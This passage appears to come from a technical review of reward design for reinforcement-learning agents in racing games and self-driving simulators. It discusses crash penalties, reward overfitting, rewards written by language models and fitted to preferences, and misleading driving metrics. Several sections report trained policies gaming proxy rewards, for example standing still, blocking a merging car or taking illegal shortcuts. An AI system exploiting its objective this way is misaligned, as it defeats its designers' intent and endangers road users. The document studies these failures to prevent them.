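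One argument for keeping crash penalties low is that a car crashes often when it starts learning, so under a heavy penalty it may correctly learn that its driving is too dangerous and stop moving. In the example of the four drives, if a full lap of progress earns 1 and leaving the track halfway loses 10, a car has to finish more than 90% of its attempts before driving earns more than parking. With a penalty of 0.6, it needs to finish only about 9%. The *Gran Turismo Sport* cars that stood still to avoid touching the walls had this problem.

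Knox and colleagues reply that designers should change the training and leave the objective alone. A designer could start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or set the true crash penalty at a level that society would accept, begin training with a much smaller one, and raise it to the true value as the driving improves. The temporary reduction is a form of shaping, and it no longer affects which policy is best once the penalty reaches its true value. They also point out that a low penalty suits only one stage of learning, because a penalty just small enough to get an untrained policy moving will let a skilled one take far too many risks.

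The reply is convincing in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it. They leave whether an agent can learn from a properly strict reward in practice as a question for future research. The wall penalty that finally worked in *Gran Turismo Sport* suggests another option. It penalised slow contact lightly and fast contact heavily, so an agent driving cautiously early in training always gained by moving.

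### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Most designers set their weights by trial and error rather than by any of these tests. They write a reward, train a car, watch how it drives and adjust the formula. Knox and colleagues object that this changes the problem to suit one attempt at solving it. They accept it when the designer is tuning shaping rewards that are separate from the true reward, or correcting the true reward because watching the car has changed the designer's view of good driving.

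Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They also studied the risk that such a reward *overfits*, meaning it does better than some alternative in the set-up where the designer tested it but worse across the range of set-ups where people might use it.

Booth and colleagues tested whether rewards that work well in one training set-up also work well in others. They used a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water in different corners. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Each reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The researchers compared 5,196 such rewards by training agents on them with different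 discount factors and learning rates, and also compared rewards across different learning algorithms. Some rewards worked well in one set-up and badly in another. Rankings of the rewards by the trained agents' true scores were largely uncorrelated between set-ups.

A DeepRacer reward can also be overfitted to one discount factor. A centreline bonus with an added speed term ranked the fast lap above the slow one at γ = 0.99 but below it at γ = 0.999, so a designer who tuned the formula at 0.99 would be misled about how it ranks the laps at 0.999. Overfitting distorts comparisons between algorithms too, because the algorithm used to tune the reward has an unfair advantage over any algorithm tested on it later.

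Booth and colleagues then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could in the grid world, choosing the algorithm, its settings and the reward themselves. Of these experts, 68% overfitted the reward to the algorithm and settings they had chosen. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the intended one, even though the world had only sixteen squares. Many had used the reward to score how good each situation was, without considering the total over an episode.

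The sample rewards for DeepRacer can lead to the same mistake. A designer can catch it before training by adding up the rewards for a few imagined laps. Overfitting takes more work to detect, because the designer has to retrain the car with another algorithm or discount factor and check whether the lap times get worse.

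## Rewards written by language models and fitted to preferences

Tuning a reward by trial and error is slow and requires an expert, who may have to start again when the task changes. Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games* that a new level or altered physics can make a game's old reward weights wrong. Language models can write code and contain some knowledge of driving, so several teams have used them to choose a reward's terms, its weights, or both.

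Someone still has to define good driving. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, a different team from the Ma and colleagues who worked on *Gran Turismo 7*, treat reward design as a search on two levels. The inner level trains a policy on a candidate reward R. The outer level scores the trained policy with a *fitness function* F and looks for the R that gives the highest

F(policy trained on R)

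People have to supply F, describe the task, and list the quantities that the reward may use, such as speed or distance along the centreline. F could simply be minus the lap time in a time trial, but it is much harder to write down for a race against other cars.

### Tuning four weights

Afonso and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 model to choose only the weights of four reward terms that people had already written. The terms covered speed, leaving the road, position across the road, and pointing along a set path. The car drove alone and had to lap as fast as possible without leaving the road. After each round of training, the model received statistics on the driving and proposed new weights. A human expert did the same task from the same statistics, and neither the expert nor the model watched the cars.

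| Round | Model: laps completed | Model: steps per completed lap | Expert: laps completed | Expert: steps per completed lap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 1,147 | 0% | – |
| 1 | 74% | 855 | 14% | 929 |
| 2 | 62% | 875 | 66% | 867 |
| 3 | 72% | 871 | 87% | 861 |
| 4 | 77% | 852 | 94% | 850 |
| 5 | 80% | 855 | 26% | 1,002 |

In the expert's rounds, the results depended heavily on the weight of the off-road penalty. With only the speed term and the off-road penalty, both weighted 1, 94% of attempts ran out of time. Adding the path term got the cars moving, but most of them left the road. Raising the penalty's weight to 10 brought the success rate to 66%, and raising it to 50 brought the rate to 94%. At 100, over half the attempts ran out of time.

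Success in that last round had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points across five training runs, so probably one or two runs learned to lap and the others did not. The paper's error bars, about six points either way, are too narrow because they treat 250 attempts by five trained cars as independent. The experiment also does not show whether a language model is needed, because Afonso and colleagues did not test an ordinary numerical optimiser, which can also search over four weights.

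Afonso and colleagues acknowledge that users still have to choose which statistics the model receives. That choice matters even in a time trial. The model's round 4 narrowly beats its round 5 on steps per completed lap, but the round 5 cars finished more laps. Before lap time can serve as F, someone has to set a penalty in seconds for an unfinished lap.

### From one sentence to a racing driver

Ma and colleagues gave their system much less to start from. Their instruction was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The drivers therefore competed in races, not time trials, all in one Mercedes on one *Gran Turismo 7* track, Lake Maggiore. Each run of the system repeated five steps four times:

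1. A language model, GPT-4o, writes ten reward functions. It receives the names and descriptions of the quantities available in the game, but not the code for the game's physics. If a function fails to run, the model receives the error message and tries again.
2. A filter compares the ten functions with judgements from earlier rounds and keeps five.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains one driver on each of the five, for a fifth of the usual training time.
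4. A vision-language model, GPT-4.1, compares every pair of drivers, using video and driving data from the first lap or the first three minutes. A statistical model turns the ten judgements into a ranking.
5. One of the researchers comments on the top driver. The comments go into the next round's instructions, along with the driver's reward code and a record of how each reward term changed during training.

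Full training takes about ten days on one graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. At that rate each candidate takes two days, so the 20 candidates in a run need about 40 days of equipment time, about four times as much as fully training the driver the search is meant to produce.

Ma and colleagues ran three versions ten times each and fully trained drivers on the final rewards. In the test races, each driver started last and had four laps to pass 19 of the game's built-in drivers. A driver counted as finishing last if it spent more time touching other cars, or more time off the course, than the worst of five GT Sophy drivers trained on the hand-written reward.

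| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers within both limits | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Drivers placed better than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Best driver's average distance to the leading car | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m |

For comparison, GT Sophy's distance was 318 m and a human expert's was 549 m. The middle column follows the method that *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced for robots. A language model writes a single reward, a person comments on a video of the result, and the model rewrites the reward.

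Human comments made the clearest difference. Ten runs are too few to distinguish 10 successes from 8, or 3 from 1, but a drop from 10 to 3 is unlikely to be due to chance. When a language model wrote the feedback instead of humans, the drivers tended to exceed the limits on contact and time off the course.

### Stand-ins for sportsmanship

The test's limits on off-course time and contact time are themselves proxies for sportsmanship. Ma and colleagues found they needed the off-course limit because some drivers gained an advantage from illegal shortcuts. Contact time is an imperfect measure of unsporting driving. A brief shove that spins a rival adds less contact time than a long, gentle rub, and forcing a rival to brake without touching them adds none.

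Ma and colleagues used the limits only to judge drivers after the search, so the search never rewarded a driver for staying just inside them. A search that used the same test as its fitness function would reward this, because contact below the limit carries no penalty.

The vision-language model's judgement is also a proxy. Ten people who knew the game also compared pairs of drivers. They agreed with one another 79% of the time, and the model agreed with them 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model agreed with them 71% of the time when given only driving data and 63% when given only video. It evidently relied mostly on the driving data, whereas the people judged from video. The model came close to the human rate, but that rate is low partly because the instruction is vague, whereas two people timing laps with a stopwatch would hardly ever disagree about which was faster.

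Of the 200 generated rewards that Ma and colleagues examined, 55% also brought back the centreline as a target, rewarding the driver for staying near it under the label "optimal path following". GT Sophy's hand-written reward has no such term. Ma and colleagues did not test these rewards separately, so how much they slow the car is unknown.

The generated rewards differed mostly in their weights. After reweighting, nearly all correlated almost perfectly with the best one on a set of recorded drives. Ma and colleagues then retrained two of the poor drivers on reweighted rewards. One improved, but the other gained places and had more collisions. Two rewards can therefore correlate closely on recorded driving and still train different drivers, because training takes the car into situations that the recordings don't cover.

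### Scoring a reward against preferences

The filter in step 2 uses the *trajectory alignment coefficient*, the score proposed in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. A person first ranks pairs of drives, and the designer then ranks the same pairs by their returns. The coefficient is

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient ranges from 1 for full agreement to −1 for complete reversal.

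The four DeepRacer drives ranked earlier are a small example: a 10-second lap on the racing line, 12-second and 24-second laps on the centreline, and a fast drive that leaves the track halfway. The correct time-trial ranking gives six pairs with no ties, so Y is zero.

| Reward | P | Q | X | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, γ = 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Progress, γ = 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.71 |
| Progress, γ = 0.99 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
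| Charge of 1 per step, no crash penalty | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The position reward and the step charge both score 0, but the step charge only needs a crash penalty added, while the position reward needs replacing. Undiscounted progress scores slightly higher than discounted progress, even though it doesn't reward going faster. A low score is a useful warning, but the designer has to look at which pairs the reward ranks wrongly to choose a repair.

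The coefficient stays the same if the whole reward is multiplied by a positive number, or if potential-based shaping shifts every return equally. It can also be used to compare drivers that sometimes crash, by taking each driver's average return.

Ma and colleagues used a simpler version without ties, and compared the average reward per step instead of the return. Averaging makes drives of different lengths comparable, but a bonus or penalty that is the same at every step shifts every average equally, so this version could not detect a missing time penalty.

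The filter's main problem was too little data. Ma and colleagues found that the coefficient needed about 100 preferences before it predicted comfortably better than chance which trained drivers the vision-language model would prefer. Each round produced only ten, so the filter had none in the first round and 30 in the last. They conclude that the filter probably contributed little to their results.

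*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports that the coefficient's average value hardly changed between samples of 25 and 100 preferences. The two findings are compatible because averaging over many random samples removes the error in any one small sample, and a stable score may still predict a trained driver's behaviour poorly.

### Learning how much progress is worth

The 2026 study first tested whether the coefficient helps people tune rewards by hand. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. All could check their weights against an expert's preferences, and six also saw the coefficient. Rewards from those six produced landings on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other five, and the six reported a workload about 30% lower. The groups were very small, though, and the 20% is an average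 of one reward that succeeded 99% of the time and four that never did.

A higher coefficient did not always mean a better lander. The game's own reward had a coefficient of 0.62, but landers trained on it reached the pad every time. Rewards that the researchers later fitted to the preferences had coefficients between 0.81 and 0.88, but landers trained on them reached the pad 70% of the time on average. The expert had also judged other factors, such as wasted fuel, so the preferences reflect more than landing on the pad. Even so, a designer who chose by coefficient alone would have rejected the reward that produced the most reliable landings.

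The second part of the study fits the weights automatically. The coefficient counts pairs, so a small change in a weight usually leaves it unchanged, and an algorithm that works by small adjustments has nothing to follow. The researchers replaced the count with a smooth version called Soft-TAC, the average over all pairs of

y × tanh(G₁ − G₂)

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two drives, and y is 1 if the first is preferred and −1 otherwise. The tanh function limits any difference in returns to between −1 and 1, so a pair that the reward ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin has little further influence on the weights. Such a pair continues to influence them strongly under cross-entropy, the standard method.

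The researchers tested both methods on a *Gran Turismo 7* time trial at the 13.6 km Circuit de la Sarthe. They took 56 solo drives by the game's built-in drivers in 19 cars and labelled 1,429 pairs by lap time, with no human judgement. Each method then learned only the weight on progress along the centreline, while the other reward terms stayed fixed. They trained new drivers with the resulting rewards, using six runs per method, and timed them in all 552 of the game's cars.

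| Reward | Weight on progress | Average lap | Cars that failed to finish a lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.0 | 276.0 s | 5.0 |
| Cross-entropy | about 0.5 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
| Soft-TAC | 3.9 to 8.2 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |

Soft-TAC cut the average lap time by 1.9% compared with the default reward. None of the preferences came from the Lake Maggiore track, but the same rewards cut about half a second from a 136-second lap there.

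The gain in speed is clear, but the preferences don't determine the size of the weight. The Soft-TAC rewards had a coefficient of 0.97 and the cross-entropy rewards 0.965, a difference of only a few pairs out of 1,429. Weights of 3.9 and 8.2 also scored the same, and almost any weight in this range ranked the recorded drives equally well. The final value therefore depended largely on the fitting method and when fitting stopped.

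Many of the labels may reflect which car was faster rather than how well it was driven. The 56 drives make 1,540 possible pairs, and the researchers used nearly all of them. If the drives were spread evenly over the 19 cars, only about 55 of those pairs would compare two drives in the same car.

The larger weight probably helped because multiplying the progress reward by seven changes the best policy in the same way as dividing every penalty by seven, so the penalties do less to discourage fast driving. The training algorithm also gives a small fixed bonus for varied actions, which matters less when the other rewards are larger. The study does not separate the two effects. An engineer could have found the same improvement without any preferences by trying weights of 1, 3 and 7 and timing the cars.

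In a companion experiment on races, the coefficient was an even poorer guide to driving behaviour. Rewards fitted to 118 preferences for timid driving scored about −0.27, meaning they ranked more pairs incorrectly than correctly. Drivers using these rewards were still timid, averaging 1.0 collisions a race against 4.4 under the default reward.

### Searching by lap time

*Eureka* searches for reward functions using a numerical fitness function. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, the system trains a policy on each, and GPT-4 then improves the reward whose policy has the highest fitness score. The resulting rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. GPT-4 can't tell from the fitness score why a reward worked, so it also receives the value of each reward term at intervals during training. Without those values, the average score fell by 29%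 on the tasks tested.

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) argue in *REvolve* that anyone who can write a good fitness function could probably write a good reward just as easily. In their system, people instead compare pairs of short videos from tasks that include simulated road driving, and a rating formula turns their choices into fitness scores. *DriveMind* (2025) warns that this kind of search can produce invalid or overfitted code, and that a variant in which the system labels its own drives may reinforce unintended biases.

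The objection by Hazra and colleagues is much weaker for a time trial. Lap time is easy to measure and ranks finished laps perfectly, but it is a poor training signal. A search over rewards can use lap time once to score each trained driver, which works well, and leave step-by-step guidance to the reward. The reward can then include terms meant only to help training, and lap time can show whether they are worth including. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar*, for example, penalised the policy for outputs beyond the range of the controls because this made training more stable.

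Each candidate reward needs its own training run before it can be scored. If each *Gran Turismo* candidate took two days, a search on *Eureka*'s scale, with 80 candidates, would take 160 days of equipment time. Shortening the runs would favour rewards that speed up early learning over those that eventually produce the fastest laps. The progress reward did worst in the tenth-scale car benchmark, where training was short, so a search with runs that brief might have discarded it.

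Nam and colleagues search directly for a trajectory, without a reward, so each trial requires one simulated lap instead of a training run. Their program describes a lap by the car's offset from the centreline and its speed, because the laws of physics largely determine the rest. It simulates a lap, records the time, and uses a statistical model to predict which change is most worth trying next. But the result is a single trajectory for one car on one track, and a separate controller has to follow it. A reward search makes more sense when the engineer needs a policy that can drive many cars, as in the Sarthe experiment, or recover after a mistake.

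## Proxy objectives on public roads

Engineers can test a racing reward by training a car on it and timing the laps, but driving on public roads has no equivalent of lap time. Knox and colleagues list eight things that make a drive good or bad: progress towards the destination, time taken, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and local residents would weigh these differently, and the right weights may vary between regions. Measurement can't settle a disagreement between two of these groups about whether a quicker but rougher drive is better.

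Most designers score each goal separately and add up the scores. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, object that a plain sum gives safety no priority over progress. Weights can correct this, but designers usually tune them by hand, and the best weights may change with the manoeuvre. Nine of the papers they reviewed left out passenger comfort.

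As in racing, a time penalty can make crashing the higher-scoring choice. If a car loses 1 point per second and 100 points for a collision that ends the episode, it scores higher by driving into an obstacle than by waiting more than 100 seconds for the road to clear. A larger collision penalty only increases how long the wait must be before crashing scores higher.

One alternative is to rank the goals, so that no amount of progress can make up for a collision. But a strict ranking can't treat two goals as equally important, and the version that Abouelazm and colleagues describe needs a hand-tuned threshold for each goal. They prefer a *rulebook*, a set of rules in order of priority, which a planner uses to look for the action that breaks the rules least. Planners already use rulebooks, but in their review Abouelazm and colleagues found no learned driver with a reward based on one.

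### The middle of the lane

A lane-centre reward makes more sense on a road than on a racetrack, because a road car gains little from taking a wider arc through a bend and other drivers expect it to stay in its lane. But the reward still describes a way of driving rather than a result, and sometimes the car should move away from the lane centre.

A car can lose lane-centre reward by driving properly. In a lane 3.5 m wide, a car 1.8 m wide driving in the middle would hit a cyclist whose handlebars reach 1.05 m from the kerb. To pass with a gap of 1.5 m, the car has to move 1.7 m to the side, which puts its middle almost on the lane marking. It also loses reward if it has to cross the marking to get around a parked van or pull over for an ambulance coming up behind.

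Newer tests in the CARLA simulator include such cases. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) describes 38 kinds of difficult situation, including roadworks that block the lane and emergency vehicles approaching from behind. The paper's own car, trained to imitate a rule-based driver, had the opposite fault. It moved into the oncoming lane to pass roadworks but stayed there once the traffic cones were out of the camera's view, and often hit oncoming traffic. A car therefore needs some notion of lanes and the ability to leave one when necessary.

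Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, found a more rigid lane rule in Roach, an earlier program trained in CARLA. A route planner chose Roach's lane in advance and set fixed points for lane changes, regardless of traffic. The episode ended if the car strayed 3.5 m from the planned lane. If another vehicle was in the way, Roach had to stop and wait for a gap, but it often failed to stop and crashed.

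Relaxing the reward did not fix this. The car still kept to the planned lane because the route was visible in its input image. Jaeger and colleagues then drew the route only at junctions and extended the car's view. Collisions with other vehicles fell by about a third, but the car took more wrong turns and completed 63% of the route, down from 94%. Much longer training later restored most of the lost route completion.

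*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025) reports a related problem on a simulated motorway. With a large reward for speed, the car only accelerated and soon crashed. With a smaller one, it learned to change lanes to avoid traffic, but then kept switching between empty lanes. Adding a reward of 0.3 per step for driving in the right-hand lane stopped this. The fix closed the loophole by adding another rule about how to drive, so the car now loses reward when it leaves that lane to pass a slower vehicle.

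### Average speed and the car on the ramp

A reward can also fail by leaving out some of the people on the road. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied this in the traffic problem where Laidlaw and colleagues' cars later blocked the on-ramps. The learned policy controlled the acceleration of a few cars, including some joining from a ramp. The true objective was short commutes with gentle acceleration, and one proxy again replaced commuting time with average speed.

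Policies with small networks let the ramp car merge, which slowed the motorway slightly, while those with larger networks stopped it on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars travel at 25 m/s, one waits to join, and merging would slow all 21 to 23 m/s. If the ramp car never moves, the average speed is 20 × 25 / 21, or 23.8 m/s, so the proxy is higher than if the car merges. Over 2 km, every journey takes 87 seconds if the ramp car merges. If it instead waits ten minutes, the others take 80 seconds each but the average journey rises to 109 seconds.

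Pan and colleagues tried four faulty proxies for traffic and varied the size of the policy's network.

| Fault in the proxy | True return fell with more capable policies | The fall was sudden |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

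They also tried five proxies in an epidemic simulation, a blood-sugar simulation and an Atari game. The true return fell for five of all nine proxies, and fell suddenly for four. They call a sudden fall a *phase transition* because the policy switches to a different kind of behaviour at some network size. An engineer extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have expected the switch.

Finer control had a similar effect to a larger network. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic policy choose its acceleration more precisely, the proxy return stayed about the same and the true return fell. Most of the proxies led to reward hacking even though they correlated positively with the true reward, some of them strongly. The average-speed proxy at the merge was the exception. Its correlation was negative, so a designer could have caught the problem by comparing the two rewards on a sample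 of drives.

A traffic authority that can't measure everyone's journey needs another way to notice a problematic policy. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people have already checked. For the average-speed proxy, they used 23 policies, 7 of which one researcher had labelled problematic. Three detectors ranked a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Each detector fell below 60% on at least one of the five proxies tested, so none was dependable.

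### Paying for the route

Jaeger and colleagues argue that driving rewards have too many terms. Roach's reward paid the car for being close to a desired speed, position and direction, all computed by hand-written rules. They replaced it with

rₜ = RCₜ × (p₁ × p₂ × …) − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in one step. Each factor *p* is 1 in normal driving and drops towards 0 for lesser faults such as speeding, uncomfortable acceleration or getting too close to a collision. Serious faults, such as a collision or running a red light, end the episode. The final penalty T is 1 if the episode ends because of a collision or a red light, and 0 if it ends any other way.

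A route yields at most 100 points, for the same reason that progress rewards add up to a fixed sum on a racetrack. This cap closes a loophole that Jaeger and colleagues had seen in Roach. Roach's desired speed at a red light was zero, so a stationary car received the full speed reward at every step with no risk of a crash. CARLA's lights stay red much longer than they stay green. Some cars learned to sit through the green and wait for the next red, and fully trained ones still slowed down as they approached a green light.

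Jaeger and colleagues compared the two rewards using CARLA's *driving score*, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. They also varied the *mini-batch*, the number of recorded steps the training algorithm averages over before each policy update. Larger batches let many simulators collect data in parallel.

| Reward | Driving score, batch of 256 | Driving score, batch of 1,024 |
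|---|---|---|
| Roach's | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

With Roach's reward and the larger batch, the car got stuck in a *local optimum*, behaviour that any small change makes worse. On many routes it stood still, which kept its rewards for position and direction high and lost only the reward for speed. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that averaging over more steps removes some of the randomness that would otherwise help the policy escape. The route reward gives no reward for standing still, so it doesn't create this kind of local optimum.

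This is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis. For a fixed amount of simulated driving, larger batches also mean fewer updates to the policy. By the end of training, the car trained with Roach's reward had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer, so it may have needed more training. The comparison still shows that the simple reward is harder to learn from with small batches, which agrees with earlier designers' reasons for adding extra terms.

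With the route reward, Jaeger and colleagues increased training from 10 million steps to 300 million and the batch size to 16,384, and the driving score rose from 31 to 64. They tested the resulting driver, CaRL, on 36 routes of 1 to 2 km.

| Driver | How it drives | Driving score | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% |
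| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning | 7 | 39% |

CaRL had 85% fewer collisions with vehicles than Roach. The reward alone doesn't explain its 42-point lead, because CaRL also had 30 times as much training, better settings and a wider view. Comparing the best results in the batch-size table, 38 and 34, isolates the reward's effect better. The reward's main benefit was allowing training on a larger scale. PDM-Lite scored highest, but it receives information from the simulator about which hazard is coming, which no real car would have.

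The second simulator, nuPlan, uses 15-second scenes from real traffic recordings and scores driving out of 100. CaRL scored 91.3 when other road users repeated their recorded movements and 90.6 when other vehicles reacted to it. In the same two conditions, the best driver trained purely by imitation scored 89.6 and 82.7, and a rule-based planner scored 92.8 and 92.1. Jaeger and colleagues tested CaRL only in simulation and leave tests on a real car to future work.

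### What the route leaves out

One of Jaeger and colleagues' principles is that a reward should specify what to do, not how to do it. Their own reward makes one exception. Outside junctions, it includes a factor *p* that falls from 1 in the middle of the lane to 0 at the lane marking. Without this factor, the car still learned to drive but ignored the lanes. On nuPlan, they had to let the car deviate by half a metre without penalty because of parked cars.

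The car in the cyclist example would therefore earn almost nothing while it passed. Without discounting, it would do better to follow the cyclist to the end of the route, since there is no penalty for arriving late. Jaeger and colleagues rely on the discount factor to make the car hurry. With their value of 0.99 and ten decisions a second, the effective horizon is about ten seconds. Following a cyclist at 5 m/s is then worth about 50 m of discounted progress. Earning nothing for five seconds and then driving at 13 m/s is worth about 78 m, so passing earns more.

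The reward also allows a great deal of risk. In CARLA, a car that stays parked earns 0 and one that crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49, so the reward fails the test that seven of nine rewards failed in Knox and colleagues' survey. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty T small so that an untrained car would not earn less by driving than by staying parked. Their guarantee that the reward and the driving score share the same perfect drive does not cover how the reward ranks imperfect drives.

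The nuPlan version passes the test, though its reward was designed to solve a different problem. Its scenes always last 15 seconds, and a car that had finished its route had nothing left to lose by crashing. Jaeger and colleagues therefore gave 60% of the reward for surviving and 40% for the route. A safely parked car now earns 60, a perfect drive 100 and a crash halfway about 50. Even so, driving earns more than parking on average if the car succeeds on just over 21% of its attempts.

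The penalty for a collision is the same whether the car hits a bollard or a pedestrian, and the reward doesn't include fuel use or the delay that the car causes to others. It does include comfort limits, but CARLA has no human data for setting them, so Jaeger and colleagues set them very loosely. A car could brake at up to 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, without a comfort penalty. The limit on nuPlan is 4.05 m/s², based on data from recorded drivers.

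On nuPlan, the reward doesn't penalise running red lights or stop signs. The official score ignores both violations, so a reward that closely matches it will too. The recorded human drivers also often appear to commit them, partly because of errors in the data.

### Scores that rise without better driving

Engineers judge self-driving cars by summary scores, which are also proxies. CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. Zimmerlin and colleagues showed that on long routes a car can therefore score higher by stopping early. For example, suppose a car drives a 12.39 km route, the average length of the official validation routes, and commits one infraction at the end of each kilometre. If each infraction multiplies its score by 0.65, the car scores about 0.6 out of 100 for finishing the route, but about 10.5 for stopping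 just before the 2 km mark.

| Distance driven before stopping | Route completed | Infraction factor | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 8.1% | 0.65 | 5.2 |
| 2 km | 16.1% | 0.42 | 6.8 |
| 3 km | 24.2% | 0.27 | 6.6 |
| 6 km | 48.4% | 0.075 | 3.7 |
| 12.39 km | 100% | 0.0057 | 0.6 |

The driving is equally good in every row, but the car that stops after 2 km scores 12 times as much as the one that completes the route. Jaeger and colleagues estimated that a driver that handled 84% of hazards correctly would score only about 0.6 on a route with 90 hazards.

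As a remedy, Zimmerlin and colleagues propose a normalised driving score, which *PlanT 2.0* (2025) adopts for long routes. Another option is to measure the share of short test drives completed without a fault, but a minor infraction then counts the same as a fatal collision. Scores from different tests are hardly comparable. Zimmerlin and colleagues' system scored 84 on drives of about 150 m in towns it had trained in, but 5.6 on the long official routes in an unfamiliar town.

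Scores can also be misleading when they penalise a driver for something that wasn't the driver's fault. CARLA counts a rear-end collision against the car under test, even when another vehicle has run a red light and rammed it. On nuPlan, a replay of the human driver's own path scored 93.5 in recorded traffic but 80.3 when the other vehicles reacted, because a replayed car can't respond to them.

Jaeger and colleagues also trained a driver with a reward that copied nuPlan's weights, and doubled the amount of training. It scored 93.9 and 93.1 in the two kinds of traffic, beating the rule-based planner in both. They advise against using this reward in general, because in CARLA it brought back the problem of the driver learning to stand still.

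On real roads, companies have reported *miles per disengagement*, the average distance driven before the automatic system switches off or a safety driver takes over. In 2021, Knox and colleagues described California's requirement to report this figure and objected that it does not account for how hard the roads were, which software the car was running or what the safety driver prevented. California also required a report of each collision, and people used these reports to calculate *miles per collision*.

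Miles per disengagement and miles per collision can move in opposite directions with no change in the car. For example, two fleets might each drive 100,000 miles with the same software. If the first fleet's safety drivers take over 100 times and prevent every collision, it records 1,000 miles per disengagement. If the second fleet's drivers take over only 20 times and let two collisions happen, it records 5,000 miles per disengagement and 50,000 per collision. The second fleet looks five times better on disengagements because its safety drivers were less careful.

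Knox and colleagues suggest reading both figures together, which helps, but a company could still improve both by choosing easier roads. Miles per fatality accounts for severity, but deaths are so rare that a test fleet would have to drive an enormous distance to measure it. Each of the three figures covers only distance and one kind of failure, two of the eight items on Knox and colleagues' list.

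### From racing to recovery

Some road tasks do have a clear objective. When a car skids, the driver has to regain control quickly without leaving the lane. Ilie and colleagues trained a policy for this task by starting from their racing policy, which had learned to drift while earning reward for progress. They expected a racing driver's skill at deliberately sliding a car and then straightening it to help with an unintended skid too.

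After 120 million steps of racing, the network that chooses the actions was kept and the critic was discarded, because the critic's predictions of racing rewards would be wrong for the new task. The policy's actions were also made more random again, so that it would explore instead of repeating its racing behaviour. The policy then trained for another 50 million steps with the recovery reward, which penalises each step and gives a positive reward for regaining control.

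In simulation, Ilie and colleagues started the car from 294 combinations of slide angle, rotation, speed and heading, many of them more extreme than any in training. The last column gives the average time of successful recoveries from the 38 starts that the simplest controller could handle.

| Controller | Starts recovered, of 294 | Time on the easier starts |
|---|---|---|
| Stanley, a conventional path follower | 38 | 0.79 s |
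| Conventional planner | 43 | 0.77 s |
| Trained on recovery only | 94 | 0.35 s |
| Recovery only, with more varied starts | 87 | 0.34 s |
| Trained on racing only | 95 | 0.97 s |
| Racing, then recovery | 109 | 0.35 s |

The policy trained only on racing recovered as often as the one trained only on recovery. It did especially well when the car's rotation was making the slide worse, which it had experienced when racing at the limit of grip. Recovery training then made it much faster. The recovery-only policy did not match this combined training when given more varied starts, or when harder starts were introduced gradually, which gave 92 recoveries. This supports the claim that racing taught something useful. But the gain over recovery training alone was 15 starts, and the table compares only one trained policy per method, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

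The progress reward probably helped by leaving the car free to drift, so it practised the slides it later had to control. Progress also did not have to be a good measure of road safety for the transfer to work, because Ilie and colleagues replaced that reward before the policy learned the final task.

They then retrained the policy for a real one-tenth-scale car and compared it with Stanley over 179 runs. The learned policy recovered from the easiest of three skids every time, while Stanley recovered 70% of the time. Their respective recovery rates were 97% and 13% for the middle skid, and 50% and 0% for the hardest. Stanley is a weak baseline because it can only steer, not brake. The real-car tests did not include a policy trained on recovery alone, so the evidence that training on racing helps comes only from simulation.

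The car drove on a smooth floor along a straight lane with no traffic, and external cameras measured its position. A system for public roads would have to estimate the slide from its own sensors and handle bends. It would also need a broader definition of recovery, because this one includes only whether the car is stable and in its lane, not whether another vehicle is in the way.
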